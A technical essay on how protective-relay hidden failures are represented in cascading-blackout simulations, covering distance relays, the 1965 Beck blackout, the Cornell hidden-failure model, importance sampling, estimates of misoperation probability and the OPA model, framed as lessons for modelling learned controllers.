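# Hidden failures of protection relays in blackout models, and what they teach about modelling opaque controllers

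## Protective relays and the idea of a hidden failure, up to 1996

An electric power grid carries power from generators to customers over transmission lines, which meet at substations that engineers call buses. Lightning, wind or an overgrown tree can short-circuit a line, and the heavy current that follows can wreck equipment. To guard against this, a protective relay measures current and voltage, and when it detects a fault, it signals a switch called a circuit breaker to disconnect the equipment. When the breaker opens a line, engineers say the line has tripped. A relay can act in less than a tenth of a second, so no operator reviews the signal before the breaker opens.

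Relays sometimes misoperate, meaning that they act when they should not or fail to act when they should. Some misoperations come from a hidden failure, a relay defect that stays unnoticed until another event exposes it and makes the relay act wrongly. This removes a second piece of equipment just after the grid has lost a first, and can lead to a cascade, in which each outage makes further outages more likely. From the 1990s, researchers included hidden failures in computer simulations of cascading blackouts, and others wrote simulations that represent all relay behaviour as a single probability.

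A similar modelling problem now arises with learned controllers, whose behaviour comes from training on data or simulation and not from written rules. Engineers can observe what such a controller does in the conditions they test, but they have no list of the conditions in which it will act harmfully. The question is how much the experience with relays can help someone simulate a system that contains these controllers.

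### How a distance relay works

The most common relay on a transmission line is the distance relay, also known as an impedance relay, and one sits at each end of the line. It divides the voltage it measures by the current to obtain the apparent impedance:

Z = V / I

Impedance is a circuit's opposition to alternating current, and a line's impedance grows with its length. In ordinary service the voltage is high and the current moderate, so the ratio of voltage to current, Z, is large. During a short circuit the current jumps and the voltage sags, and Z drops to roughly the impedance of the wire between the relay and the fault. Z therefore indicates the distance to the fault.

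The relay compares Z with three thresholds, one for each of its zones. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes the usual arrangement. Zone 1 covers the nearest 80% of the line and trips without delay. Zone 2 covers the whole line and a little more, and trips after a slight delay, because a relay cannot reliably distinguish a fault just inside the far end of its line from one just beyond it. Zone 3 reaches farthest and trips slowest, as backup for faults well beyond the relay's own line in case the nearer relay or breaker does not work. The delays allow time for the nearer equipment to clear a fault first. Once it does, Z recovers and the more distant relay's timer resets.

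A relay with no defective components can trip on overload, because the ratio V / I does not indicate why it is small. If the current on a line doubles because a parallel line has gone out, and the voltage falls by 10%, Z drops to 45% of its former value without any fault. Zone 3 is then the element most likely to trip, since its threshold is closest to the impedance of ordinary load. The Task Force concluded that commonly used relays cannot distinguish the currents and voltages of a spreading cascade from those of a fault. It traced many of the line trips of 2003 to zone 3 elements, or zone 2 elements with similar settings, responding to overload.

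### Dependability against security

Engineers want a relay to be both dependable and secure, but improving one usually weakens the other. Barnes, Mate and Tabarez (2021), in *The Risk of Hidden Failures to the United States Electrical Grid*, describe dependability as always clearing a fault on the protected equipment and security as never misoperating when no fault has occurred there. A longer zone 3 reach makes it more likely that some relay will clear a fault when the nearest one fails, but it also brings the threshold closer to the impedance of a heavily loaded line.

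Relay designers usually favour dependability, which makes sense for a single relay. An uncleared fault can destroy a transformer, while an unnecessary trip on a healthy grid normally does little harm, because planners build grids to withstand the loss of any one element. This reasoning no longer holds when the unnecessary trip is the second or third loss within a few seconds. Thorp and Wang (2001), in *Computer Simulation of Cascading Disturbances in Electric Power Systems*, argued along these lines that relay design gains dependability by reducing the security of the grid as a whole, and they called hidden failures the natural result.

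### The blackout of 1965

When a line trips, generators keep producing power and customers keep drawing it, so the flow that line was carrying moves at once to whatever lines still connect them. If those lines were already near their tripping thresholds, they trip as well.

That happened on 9 November 1965 at the Sir Adam Beck No. 2 hydroelectric plant, on the Ontario side of the Niagara River. The US Federal Power Commission (1965) investigated on the president's orders and reconstructed the sequence in its report a month later. Five 230-kilovolt lines carried power north from Beck towards Toronto. At 5:16:11 p.m. a backup relay on one of them tripped its line. The flow shifted to the other four, each of which then carried more than its own backup relay allowed, and all four tripped in about two and a half seconds. About 1,500 megawatts that had been serving the Toronto area reversed direction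 and surged into New York State. Within four seconds of the first trip the interconnected region had split into separate pieces, and the failure eventually affected an estimated 30 million people.

The first line to trip had no fault. Its relay tripped it because the load reached about 375 megawatts, a threshold that Ontario Hydro, the utility, had set in January 1963. The utility had reassessed its backup protection after a 1956 fault in which a breaker at Beck failed to open and the plant lost all its generation. It broadened the relays' reach so that they would respond to faults beyond the next switching point down the line, which required a threshold well below what the line could safely carry. This did no harm in 1963 because flows were much lower. By November 1965 the average flow on the line had reached 356 megawatts, partly because emergency outages at another Ontario plant had increased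 imports from the United States. An ordinary fluctuation then raised the flow to the threshold. Ontario Hydro told the commission that the system's operators did not know about the setting.

The utility corrected a failure of dependability and, years later, met a failure of security. The relay worked exactly as set, but a setting that had been reasonable for the flows of 1963 was wrong for those of 1965, though nobody had touched it. Whether that counts as a defect depends on whether the setting is judged by the conditions at the moment of the trip or by those its designers had in mind. The commission's findings give some support to the view that the relay was sound and the conditions unforeseen. Designers at the St. Lawrence plant had provided for losing the lines to Canada and had arranged for some generators there to trip automatically, whereas at Niagara nobody had anticipated losing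 all five northern lines at once. The five relays also shared the same backup role and the same 1963 modification, so the four later trips were not independent accidents.

### Calculating where the power goes

To simulate such a sequence, a program has to work out the new flows after every trip. The full equations of an alternating-current grid are nonlinear and sometimes fail to yield a solution for a badly damaged network, so many blackout models use a simpler substitute, the DC power flow. This is a linear approximation that ignores losses, voltage and timing. For a line between buses i and j it gives

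F_ij = (θ_i − θ_j) / x_ij

where F is the power on the line, x is its reactance (the part of impedance that dominates on high-voltage lines), and θ is the phase angle at each bus, meaning how far ahead or behind its alternating voltage runs. The flows at each bus must also balance what generators put in and customers take out. Together these conditions form a set of linear equations that a computer solves almost instantly.

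Chen, Thorp and Dobson (2005), in *Cascading dynamics and mitigation assessment in power system disturbances*, state that the DC approximation assumes nominal voltage at every bus, negligible line resistance, and angle differences small enough that each roughly equals its sine. It is called DC because it matches a direct-current circuit, with angles in place of voltages and power in place of current.

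A distance relay responds to the impedance Z = V / I, but the DC power flow holds V constant. A model built on it can show that a line is overloaded, but it cannot represent the voltage sag that helps to pull Z into zone 3. Researchers who use such a model therefore have to represent relay behaviour with an added rule.

### Defect, exposing event and region of vulnerability

The systematic study of relay defects in blackouts began with a small group of protection engineers: Surachet Tamronglak and Arun Phadke at Virginia Tech, James Thorp at Cornell University, and Stanley Horowitz. In *Anatomy of power system blackouts and preventive strategies*, a 1994 Virginia Tech report for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, they defined a hidden failure as a defect, such as a failed component, an inappropriate setting or an incorrect external connection, that remains undetected until another system event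 causes it to initiate a cascading outage. Tamronglak, Horowitz and colleagues (1996) presented the same idea to a wider engineering readership in *Anatomy of power system blackouts* and identified hidden failures as the most troublesome failures of protection systems.

A hidden failure causes a false trip only when an existing defect coincides with an event that exposes it. *A Methodology to Assess and Rank the Effects of Hidden Failures* (Elizondo, 2003) shows why, using two contacts in series in a breaker's trip circuit. Each contact closes under a different condition, and the line should trip only when both conditions hold. If the second contact welds shut, the line stays in service and the defect can go unnoticed for months or years, because the first contact still holds the circuit open. The next time the first condition occurs alone, the line trips without cause. Had both contacts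 welded shut, the line would have tripped immediately and a repair crew would have found the fault that day.

Whether a broken communication channel stays hidden depends on the line protection scheme that uses it. In a directional comparison blocking scheme, the relays at the two ends of a line share a channel. When one relay detects a fault outside the line, it sends a signal that blocks the other from tripping. The channel is otherwise silent, so a break in it goes unnoticed until an outside fault occurs, no blocking signal arrives, and a healthy line trips. The unblocking version of the scheme sends the blocking tone continuously, so the same break is apparent immediately, as Barnes and colleagues observe.

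The region of vulnerability of a hidden failure is the part of the grid in which an event would trigger it. Tamronglak's dissertation, *Analysis of power system disturbances due to relay hidden failures* (1994), examined the relay schemes then common on transmission lines, assigned such a region to each failure mode, and found that the region's extent depends largely on the relay's settings. It also proposed a vulnerability index to rank the regions by importance, based on how stable the grid remains after contingencies inside each one.

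### A four-bus example

A small invented grid shows how these parts work together. A generator at bus 1 produces 300 megawatts, and all the customers are at bus 4. Buses 2 and 3 are switching stations with neither generation nor load. Five lines connect the buses. Line 1–4 runs directly from the generator to the customers, lines 1–2 and 2–4 form a second path, and lines 1–3 and 3–4 form a third. All five lines have the same reactance, and each can carry 220 megawatts.

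The DC power flow sends half as much power along a path with twice the reactance, which gives the flows below, in megawatts.

| State of the grid | Line 1–4 | Path 1–2–4 | Path 1–3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lines in service | 150 | 75 | 75 |
| Line 2–4 out | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Lines 2–4 and 3–4 out | 300 | 0 | 0 |

The grid survives the loss of any one line. If line 1–4 goes, for instance, each roundabout path carries 150.

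The relay at bus 3, which protects line 3–4, now has a defect that Barnes and colleagues describe. The timer that should delay zone 2 or zone 3 has failed in the closed position, so the relay trips at once for any fault within that zone. The defect has no effect on ordinary days. Then lightning strikes line 2–4 close to bus 4, and the relays on that line disconnect it. A sound relay at bus 3 would have started its zone 2 timer and reset when the fault cleared, but the defective one trips line 3–4 immediately. All 300 megawatts move to line 1–4, which can carry only 220. When that line trips too, bus 4 loses all power.

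The location of the strike matters. Suppose that zone 2 at bus 3 reaches 120% of the length of its own line. It then covers only the first fifteenth of line 2–4, counting from bus 4, rather than the first fifth, because line 1–4 also feeds current into the fault. Line 1–4 supplies twice as much current as arrives through bus 3, so the current beyond bus 4 is three times what the relay at bus 3 measures, and each stretch of line 2–4 adds three times its true impedance to Z. Zone 2 also covers a similarly short stretch of line 1–4. Elizondo found the same effect on a 127-bus test system, where currents feeding in from other lines kept regions of vulnerability from spreading. The region is larger if the broken timer belongs to zone 3. With the setting that Thorp and Wang used in their simulations, 80% of the relay's own line plus 120% of the next, zone 3 would cover a third of line 2–4, or all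 of it without the extra current.

If the broken zone 2 timer is instead in the relay at bus 1 that protects line 1–2, the region of vulnerability is a full fifth of line 2–4, three times as long as before, because no other line feeds bus 2. But a strike there does no further harm, because line 2–4 has to trip anyway, and without it line 1–2 leads nowhere. Losing both leaves line 1–4 carrying 200 megawatts and the other path 100, as in the second row of the table. The defect with the larger region would have the lower vulnerability index, so a utility with money to replace only a few relays needs both quantities.

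Thorp and Wang traced a longer chain through a larger, five-bus network. After a disturbance, one line trips correctly. This exposes the relays on two neighbouring lines and also a generator's relay, because the generator has been pushed past its reactive power limits. The generator then trips wrongly, which exposes more line relays. One of these also trips wrongly, and the sequence ends in a system-wide blackout.

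Later simulations replaced the region of vulnerability with a cruder rule. When a line trips, they treat every line that shares an end with it as exposed, meaning that the relays on those lines could act wrongly. In the four-bus grid, losing line 2–4 exposes lines 1–2, 1–4 and 3–4 equally, regardless of where the lightning struck or what condition their relays are in. The rule has some support from Barnes and colleagues, who report that regions of vulnerability typically extend no further than adjacent lines and substations. But it discards the information about relay settings and fault position that made the original concept precise, and the simulations have to use a probability of wrong tripping instead.

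### Where the defects come from

The 1994 definition covers component failures, wiring errors and wrong settings, which differ in how easy they are to find. Component failures include stuck timers, welded contacts and short-circuited restraint coils in older differential relays. These relays compare the currents entering and leaving a transformer or other equipment, and the coils keep them from tripping on small mismatches. If the coils short-circuit, the relay may trip under high load or when an operator energises the transformer. Wiring errors include a current sensor connected backwards. Wrong settings are the hardest to find, because the relay passes every test of whether it follows its settings.

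Elizondo had earlier attempted a full inventory in a Virginia Tech thesis, *Hidden Failures in Protection Systems* (2000). He listed 33 hidden failure modes in the protection of generators, buses, transformers and lines, and in special schemes that protect a wider area. He also used published reports to identify hidden failures in real disturbances. Such a list was possible because relay logic is explicit. An engineer can take the diagram, suppose that one element is stuck open or closed, and work out what the relay will do wrong, but this method does not work for a device that has no such diagram.

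Barnes and colleagues explain that computerised relays have removed some of these modes, because they have no mechanical timers to jam and monitoring equipment can detect a reversed sensor or a missing signal. But self-tests miss defects in the input and output circuits, and they cannot establish whether a setting suits the surrounding grid. Utilities need maintenance to find these problems, and there is evidence that maintenance becomes the main source of hidden failures, because a technician may forget to restore the original settings after a test. The software can also have defects. By 2003 another Virginia Tech dissertation, *Risk Assessment of Power System Catastrophic Failures*, had classed software faults in protection systems as hidden failures, alongside hardware faults.

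### How often relays were involved

Much of the case for studying hidden failures has rested on one statistic. In 1996 Phadke and Thorp reported in *Expose hidden failures to prevent cascading outages* that relays had been "involved in one way or another" in 75% of major disturbances. The figure came from significant disturbances reported by the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry's reliability body, for 1984 to 1988. They described a common scenario in which a nearby fault, an overload or a reversal of flow exposed a hidden defect, and they proposed computer-based supervision for the relays with the highest vulnerability indices.

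The number's meaning changed as others repeated it. In 2005, Chen and colleagues gave it as more than 70% and kept the caution that the relays were not necessarily the initiating event. Elizondo, describing the results of the Virginia Tech project, wrote that hidden failures had contributed to the worsening of 70 to 80% of wide-area disturbances. That is a far stronger claim, because it implies that every relay involved was defective. Barnes and colleagues cite 70% for a different quantity, the share of double outages that relay misoperations cause.

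A relay's involvement in a disturbance is weak evidence that it made the disturbance worse, because relays exist to disconnect equipment and so take part in almost every serious disturbance. A storm that short-circuits five lines produces five relay operations, all of them correct. To learn whether relays make disturbances worse, we would also need to know how often they acted wrongly in disturbances that stayed minor, which a count of major disturbances does not include.

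Chen and colleagues' examples also differ in kind. In 1965 a relay tripped on load current. In the New York City blackout of 1977 some relays failed to trip, which is a failure of dependability. In the western disturbances of the summer of 1996 relays operated incorrectly. Thorp and Wang listed 1965 among the blackouts with incorrect relay operations, although the Federal Power Commission reported that the relay operated at its setting. A statistic that combines these cases cannot show how many relays were defective and how many were sound but operated in conditions that their designers had not foreseen.

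The 75% figure is still a good reason to include some relay action in any model of a cascade. It does not measure how often an exposed relay trips wrongly, so the people who built the first simulations had to assume a rate.

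## Simulating hidden failures directly, 1998–2005

In the decade after 1996, James Thorp and three doctoral students at Cornell University, Koeunyi Bae, Hongye Wang and Jie Chen, built hidden failures into simulations of blackouts. Bae and Wang wanted to find the relays whose failure would do the most damage, while Chen wanted to know why North America had so many large blackouts. They all used the simple rule that a trip exposes the neighbouring lines.

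The western blackout of 2 July 1996 had followed that pattern. A flashover took out a 345-kilovolt line near the Jim Bridger power station, a relay wrongly tripped a second line from the same station, and an automatic protection scheme then disconnected two of the station's generating units.

### Why rare events need importance sampling

Bae and Thorp (1998), in *An Importance Sampling Application*, simulated a simplified version of the western North American grid with 179 buses, 203 lines and 29 generators. The obvious way to estimate the probability ρ of a cascade is to run the simulation N times and count the cascades. To be 95% confident of an estimate within 20% of the truth, they calculated, one needs about

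N = 100 / ρ

runs. A one-in-a-million cascade therefore takes 100 million runs, and each run needs a new power flow after every trip. Computers of the time could not do this for a real grid.

Importance sampling gets round the problem by making misoperations far more likely in the simulation than in reality and then correcting the result. *Anatomy of power system blackouts and preventive strategies* had already proposed the technique for hidden failures. The program multiplies the observed frequency of each sequence of trips by a weight:

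estimated probability = (N_occurring / N_total) × (P_actual / P_simulated)

Here N_occurring is the number of runs that produced the sequence, N_total is the total number of runs, and the two P's are the sequence's probabilities under the real and the altered rates. The sequence occurs in proportion to P_simulated, and the weight cancels this factor, so the estimate is correct on average.

In an example network that Bae and Thorp drew, a line trips correctly and exposes four others. One of those trips wrongly and exposes four more, two of which also trip wrongly and cut off a bus. The sequence requires three exposed relays to misoperate and five to behave properly. If an exposed relay misoperates 1% of the time, the probability of the sequence is 0.01³ × 0.99⁵, a little under one in a million, and observing it about 100 times would take about 105 million runs. If the program uses 50% instead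 of 1%, the probability becomes 0.5⁸, or 1 in 256. The same number of occurrences then takes about 26,000 runs, and each carries a weight of about 0.00024.

If the altered rates favour the wrong relays, the program can miss important sequences. Bae and Thorp found that the typical sequences changed when they changed the rule for altering the rates, so they randomised the rule. They also tried recording each distinct sequence once and adding up the sequences' actual probabilities. The sum is a lower bound because it leaves out any sequence the program never finds.

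In one set of their simulations, line 200 tripped first and the misoperation probability was 0.09. A thousand runs produced 163 sequences, seven of which accounted for nearly all of the total probability of 0.0104. The most likely sequence had a probability of 0.0081, or 0.09 squared, because it ended after two relays misoperated. It ended that early because the program counted the isolation of any single bus as a major disturbance, a definition the researchers planned to replace.

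Importance sampling reduces the computation needed to simulate rare events, but it doesn't correct an error in the assumed misoperation rate, because P_actual contains that rate. For a sequence of five misoperations, doubling the rate multiplies the estimated probability by about 32.

In a follow-up, *Detecting and Improving the Vulnerable Links in the Power Network*, Bae and Thorp halved the misoperation probability of one line at a time on a 39-bus model of the New England grid. Three lines close together gave the largest reductions in blackout probability, and improving all three at once reduced it further. The paper also offers a proof that making one relay less likely to misoperate can never make a blackout more likely. This holds in the simulation, where every hidden failure is an unwanted trip. Because the simulation leaves out failures to trip, it could not show how much less dependable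 a more secure relay would be.

### Ranking the relays of New York

*Enhancing Reliability of Power Protection Systems Economically in the Post-Restructuring Era*, by Wang and Thorp, extended the simulations to a grid of realistic size, the New York Power Pool's network of 2,935 buses and 6,571 lines. Thorp and Wang gave a fuller account in 2001. They used the full alternating-current equations instead of the DC approximation, so their program could calculate the impedance that each relay measures. An exposed relay's probability of misoperating was constant while that impedance was below three times the relay's zone 3 setting, and fell exponentially at higher impedances. Generators could also trip wrongly, with a higher probability once they passed their reactive power limits.

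If a blackout involves N exposures, and the first n of them lead to false trips, its probability is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ × (1 − pₙ₊₁) × … × (1 − p_N)

Multiplying this probability by the load lost gives the blackout's expected loss. A relay's vulnerability is the sum of the expected losses of all the blackouts it is involved in, divided by the grid's total load.

The product treats each misoperation as independent once the flows are known. This is a strong assumption, because the five relays at Beck in 1965 shared a single setting policy. If five relays each fail independently 2% of the time, the probability that all five fail together is about three in a billion. If one mistake, present 2% of the time, affects all five, that probability is 2%.

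Thorp and Wang could calculate the probability of each path from a formula, so they saw no reason to simulate the same path repeatedly, as importance sampling does. They treated the possible blackouts as a tree, with the first line to trip at the root and a further trip at every branching. Their program followed one branch downwards, triggering one hidden failure at a time whenever no line was overloaded. It returned to the root when the expected loss fell below half the average for the significant blackouts already found, or when the path exceeded 50 events. On a cluster of 256 processors, it found 41,053 blackouts of more than 10 megawatts each.

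The two most vulnerable relays were on lines from Buchanan to the neighbouring Indian Point power plant and to Millwood. They scored 1.000 and 0.993 on a scale where the highest vulnerability is 1, while the third relay scored only 0.122. Thorp and Wang then asked which ten relays a utility should replace first if each new relay halves the probability of misoperation. The best ten included the relays ranked 1st, 2nd and 4th in vulnerability, but also those ranked 17th, 18th and 20th, and left out the 3rd. This is probably because vulnerable relays are often involved in the same blackouts. Once a utility has replaced one relay on a path, replacing another on the same path prevents less additional loss than its ranking suggests.

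As support, Thorp and Wang cited a real disturbance of 26 April 1995 in the same part of the state as one of their simulated cascades. Someone had left shorting bars on a test block at Volney station, so a relay acted as though a breaker had failed and disconnected the line between Volney and Scriba. A real fault followed at Volney, and then a distance relay at Clay station misoperated and another line went out. The simulated cascade began on a line at Clay, took out lines around Volney and Scriba through both hidden failures and overloads, and cut off 1,800 megawatts of generation. The resemblance shows that the simulated cascade is physically plausible, but they picked the event from a database because it resembled their results, so it is weak evidence that the ranking is right.

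Thorp and Wang also said that they had not modelled the actual relays in New York. In their model, every line relay had the same misoperation curve, and every line was equally likely to trip first. They expected that most, if not all, of the ten relays on their replacement list already had reduced misoperation probabilities, and that a search for the next ten would be more appropriate. The ranking therefore measures where a misoperation would do the most harm, which an engineer can calculate from the network without knowing the condition of the relays.

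### The Cornell model

Chen's first version appeared in Chen, Thorp and Parashar (2001), in *Analysis of Electric Power System Disturbance Data*, which called it the DC fuse model, because each line carries something like a fuse that may blow at the wrong moment. It dropped the full equations for the DC power flow, and with them the voltages that a distance relay needs. The misoperation probability became a function of the power on the line. Chen and colleagues published the mature version in 2005. In outline it runs as follows:

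1. Choose a line at random as the first to trip.
2. Remove it and recalculate all flows with the DC power flow.
3. Compare every flow with the line's limit, and trip a line that is above it.
4. If no line is above its limit, find the exposed lines, meaning those connected to the line that tripped last, and use the misoperation probability to decide whether one of them trips wrongly. If several might, trip only the one with the highest probability.
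5. Check whether the grid is still connected.
6. If it has split into islands, simulate each island separately.
7. If necessary, change the output of the generators and shed load until every flow is within its limit.
8. If no further line is going to trip, record the load lost, the sequence of trips and its probability. Otherwise return to step 2.

The program repeats this for many random first lines, with importance sampling to make long cascades common.

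For an exposed line, let r be the flow divided by the line's limit. The misoperation probability is then

- p, a small constant, when r is below 1
- p + (1 − p)(r − 1) / 0.4 when r is between 1 and 1.4
- 1 when r is 1.4 or more.

The model sets a line's misoperation probability to zero after the line's first exposure in a cascade. Earlier versions used the same probability at every exposure. The change fits the idea of a hidden failure, since a relay with a welded contact should trip wrongly the first time and a healthy relay should not trip wrongly at all. It also makes the cascade spread outwards to newly exposed lines, which Chen and colleagues found consistent with the disturbances NERC had recorded. The change is less convincing for a line that loses a neighbour first at one end and later at the other, because each end has its own relay and the second loss may expose one that the first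 did not.

Step 7, redispatch, is an optimisation that finds the smallest total load shedding for which generation plus shed load equals demand, every generator stays within its range, and no line exceeds its limit. In most of the simulations, redispatch happened after every third trip and whenever the grid split.

The four-bus grid from the previous section shows how the parts combine. Line 2–4 trips first. No remaining line is above its limit of 220 megawatts, so the program moves to step 4, where lines 1–2, 1–4 and 3–4 are exposed. Suppose line 3–4 misoperates. Line 1–4 now carries all 300 megawatts, or 1.36 times its limit. If redispatch comes first, the operators shed 80 megawatts and keep supplying the other 220. Otherwise, step 3 trips line 1–4 and the customers lose all 300 megawatts.

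### Certain trips and the misoperation curve

With p at 0.01, the curve gives line 1–4 in that example a 91% chance of tripping, but step 3 always trips it, so the two rules conflict as written. The program checks for exposed lines only when no line is above its limit, so it never uses the sloping part of the curve between 1 and 1.4. The 2001 version has the same order of steps and the same conflict.

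Perhaps the limit in step 3 was a higher emergency rating, but neither paper mentions two limits. The simplest reading is that the slope has no effect. On that reading, an exposed line within its limit trips with probability p, and any line above its limit always trips, exposed or not. The instruction to trip the line with the highest probability then cannot single out a line, because all the candidates have the same p.

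Step 4 covers defective relays, while step 3 covers equipment that disconnects an overloaded line, which a sound relay may do. The model therefore includes both kinds of harmful trip, although its name refers to only one. Only the trips caused by defects are random. Overload trips follow a fixed rule that does not account for relay settings, which can differ from the line's limit. At Beck the relays tripped well below what the lines could safely carry, and a relay on another line might tolerate much more than the limit.

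### What the simulations found

Chen was mainly interested in the distribution of blackout sizes. In the NERC records for 1984 to 1999, this distribution had a power-law tail, meaning that the chance of a blackout larger than x falls as x to the power −β. For power lost in western blackouts, Chen and colleagues in 2001 measured β at 1.07, so a blackout twice as large was a little less than half as likely. In their simulation of the 179-bus grid, β was 1.2 when load grew slowly over 6,000 simulated days and 1.37 when load was constant. They were unsure how much of a real cascade the model captured, and presented it as an alternative to two general theories of complex systems that also produce power laws.

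The 2005 study changed one parameter at a time. By default, loading was at the critical level described below, p was 0.01, spare generating capacity was 5%, and redispatch occurred after every third trip.

On a standard 118-bus test grid, the expected loss rose slowly with loading, the average ratio of flow to limit across all lines, until loading reached about 0.79, and steeply after that. At 0.79 the distribution of blackout sizes showed some sign of a power-law tail, though over a short range because the grid is small. At 0.65 and 0.93 it looked closer to exponential. For the 179-bus grid, *First year progress report* (Carreras, Dobson and Thorp, 2001) put the critical loading at about 0.75 and found a power-law tail both there and at 0.85, so the two grids behaved differently above the critical loading. Part of the 179-bus distribution was an artefact, because the program did not let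 60 transformers or 45 artificial lines trip, which stopped some cascades at a medium size.

Spinning reserve is capacity that running generators can add at short notice. On the 179-bus grid, the power-law tail appeared with reserves of 1% and 10% of load but became more exponential at 20%. Chen and colleagues warned that this protection is temporary if demand keeps growing and nobody strengthens the lines, because reserve power cannot reach customers over a line that is already full. The simulation also spread the reserves evenly, whereas a city with few lines leading into it needs reserves within the city.

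Lowering p made the tail steeper, so large blackouts became rarer, but the power law remained. Chen and colleagues discussed cutting p from 0.02 to 0.005 on every line at once as an upper bound on what better relays could achieve, since no utility could afford it. Redispatching after every trip instead of every fourth did more, reducing the expected loss by almost 60%. This too is an upper bound, because it assumes that operators find and carry out the best response before the next line trips, and at Beck four lines tripped in about two and a half seconds.

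Separating the certain trips in step 3 from the random ones in step 4 helps explain why p has a small effect. If a cascade consisted only of independent hidden failures, each further trip would multiply the cascade's probability by roughly the same small number and add roughly the same loss, so the distribution of sizes would fall off exponentially. Chen and colleagues make this argument for a lightly loaded grid, where outages hardly affect one another. A power-law tail requires outages that make further outages more likely, which in this model happens through overload. Better relays reduce the number of cascades that start or continue through a defect, but they do not stop an overloaded line from tripping.

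Carreras and colleagues compared the Cornell model with OPA, which has no separate hidden failures, and with CASCADE, a very simple model with neither relays nor a network. In CASCADE, whenever one of n identical lines fails, every other line gains the same small load. When that load is 1/(2n) of a line's capacity, close to the average they calculated for the 179-bus grid, the critical loading is 0.75, the same as in the Cornell model. The exact match may well be luck, but the threshold and the heavy tail clearly do not require defective relays. The 2005 paper itself attributes them to the loading-dependent failures that these models share. A match with the NERC tail is therefore poor evidence that the Cornell model represents relay defects correctly.

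### Estimating p

Chen and colleagues first adjusted p until the simulated tail resembled the NERC data, whose exponent they put between −1 and −2. This gave a value on the order of 0.01. The test is not very demanding, because the target range is wide and the tail changes only moderately with p.

They then checked the value with a separate calculation. About 150 disturbances had occurred in the western grid in 16 years. They assumed that a cascade could begin in any cycle of the 60-hertz supply, which makes about 30 billion opportunities, and that a typical cascade needs five hidden failures. Then

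p⁵ ≈ 150 / (16 × 365 × 24 × 60 × 60 × 60) ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁹

and p is about 0.02, the same order of magnitude as before.

The result depends heavily on the chosen length of an opportunity and number of failures. Chen and colleagues wrote that major disturbances typically involve four to five hidden failures. Thorp's earlier papers with Bae and with Wang, also relying on NERC reports, put the number of unlikely events at six or seven. The table repeats the calculation for these alternatives. The present author calculated all the figures except the one for five failures and one opportunity per cycle.

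| One opportunity per | 4 failures | 5 failures | 6 failures | 7 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60-hertz cycle | 0.008 | 0.022 | 0.041 | 0.065 |
| minute | 0.065 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| hour | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.38 |

Counting one opportunity per hour instead of one per cycle raises p from about 0.02 to about 0.25. Counting four failures instead of five lowers it to about 0.008. The largest value in the table is about 45 times the smallest.

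The cycle is also hard to defend as the unit for counting opportunities. In the Cornell model, no relay is exposed until a first line has tripped, so each first trip should count as one opportunity, and lines in the western grid trip far less often than 60 times a second. One opportunity an hour is probably more realistic, but it implies that a quarter of exposed relays misoperate, which is hard to believe of equipment that usually works.

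One problem is that the formula allows for only one path to each disturbance. If every trip exposes four lines that could each continue the cascade, there are 4⁵ paths and the required p falls by a factor of four, from 0.25 to about 0.06. Some of the trips in a real cascade are overloads, not hidden failures, which reduces the number of hidden failures and lowers p again. If several relays share a defect, the fifth power does not apply. The agreement between the two estimates of p is therefore weak evidence, because they would have disagreed under other reasonable assumptions.

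The fifth root also makes the error look less important than it is. The number of opportunities differs by a factor of 216,000 between the first and last rows of the table, but for five failures p differs by a factor of less than 12. Predicting how often a chain of five misoperations will occur requires raising p to the fifth power, so an error of a factor of nearly 12 in p becomes a factor of more than 200,000 in the prediction.

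Chen and colleagues wrote that their results reflect the behaviour of real grids qualitatively but not necessarily quantitatively, because they lacked data on loads, the likelihood of initiating events and the hidden failure probability. They described the misoperation rule as "merely a conceptual representation" of protection, which in practice involves many types of relay and the coordination between them. They also noted that the DC power flow leaves out voltage problems and frequency oscillations, either of which can contribute to a cascade. These gaps affect comparisons within the model, such as fast against slow redispatch, less than they affect forecasts of how often blackouts will happen. But even the 60% reduction was calculated for one grid, at its critical loading, with p fixed at 0.01.

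## The OPA model and its single overload probability, 2001–2007

While Chen was adding relay misoperation to the Cornell model, Ian Dobson of the University of Wisconsin, Benjamin Carreras and Vickie Lynch of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and David Newman of the University of Alaska wrote a blackout simulation with no relays. They wanted to explain why large blackouts keep occurring although engineers correct the causes of each one. They named the model OPA, after Oak Ridge, the Power Systems Engineering Research Center (PSERC) at Wisconsin, and Alaska.

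*An initial model for complex dynamics in electric power system blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2001) represented lines, generators and loads but no protective relays, so it did not model hidden failures explicitly. Two probabilities cover everything that can take a line out of service. The first, h0, is the probability that a line fails at the start because of weather, operator error or equipment malfunction, and the paper's examples include false line trips. The second, h1, is the probability that an overloaded line goes out, "either automatically or by operator action". Later papers renamed them p0 and p1.

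A defective relay can therefore contribute to p0, and a sound relay that trips on heavy load can contribute to p1. But OPA does not distinguish outages caused by a defective relay from those caused by a storm, or outages caused by a sound relay from those caused by an operator opening the line by hand.

### A simulated day

OPA allows one cascade a day and calculates it at the day's peak load:

1. Set the day's loads and generator outputs, and calculate the flows with the DC power flow.
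2. Take out each line at random with probability p0.
3. If a line has gone out, or a line or generator is over its limit, redispatch the power until everything is within its limits. List the lines that were overloaded along the way.
4. Take out each line on that list with probability p1.
5. If step 4 took out any lines, return to step 3. Otherwise stop.

The redispatch in step 3 finds the combination of generation and load with the lowest cost, where

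cost = (total change in generator output) + 100 × (total load shed)

The program weights a megawatt of shed load 100 times as heavily as a megawatt of shifted generation, so it sheds load only when there is almost no alternative. A day counts as a blackout if the program sheds any load or finds no solution, so a cascade that only reroutes power does not count.

The program tests the overloaded lines after redispatch has brought every flow within its limit, so an "overloaded" line is one that redispatch has left at its limit. Carreras, Lynch and colleagues (2004), in *Complex dynamics of blackouts in power transmission systems*, counted a line as overloaded if its flow was within 1% of its limit. Such a line goes out with probability p1, while a line at 98% of its limit stays in service.

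### Growth, upgrades and the sandpile

Between one day and the next, two slow processes change the grid. Demand grows by an average factor λ:

P(k+1) = λ × P(k)

where P(k) is the load on day k. If there was a blackout, engineers also strengthen the lines that were overloaded or went out in it:

F_max(k+1) = μ × F_max(k)

where F_max is a line's limit. Other lines keep their old limits. Dobson and colleagues track each line's fractional overload M, its flow divided by its limit, which rises by the factor λ on an ordinary day and changes by λ/μ after a blackout that involved the line. Since μ is larger than λ, the upgrade brings M down. This one factor stands for everything that engineers do after a blackout, including repairs, better maintenance, new operating rules and new equipment.

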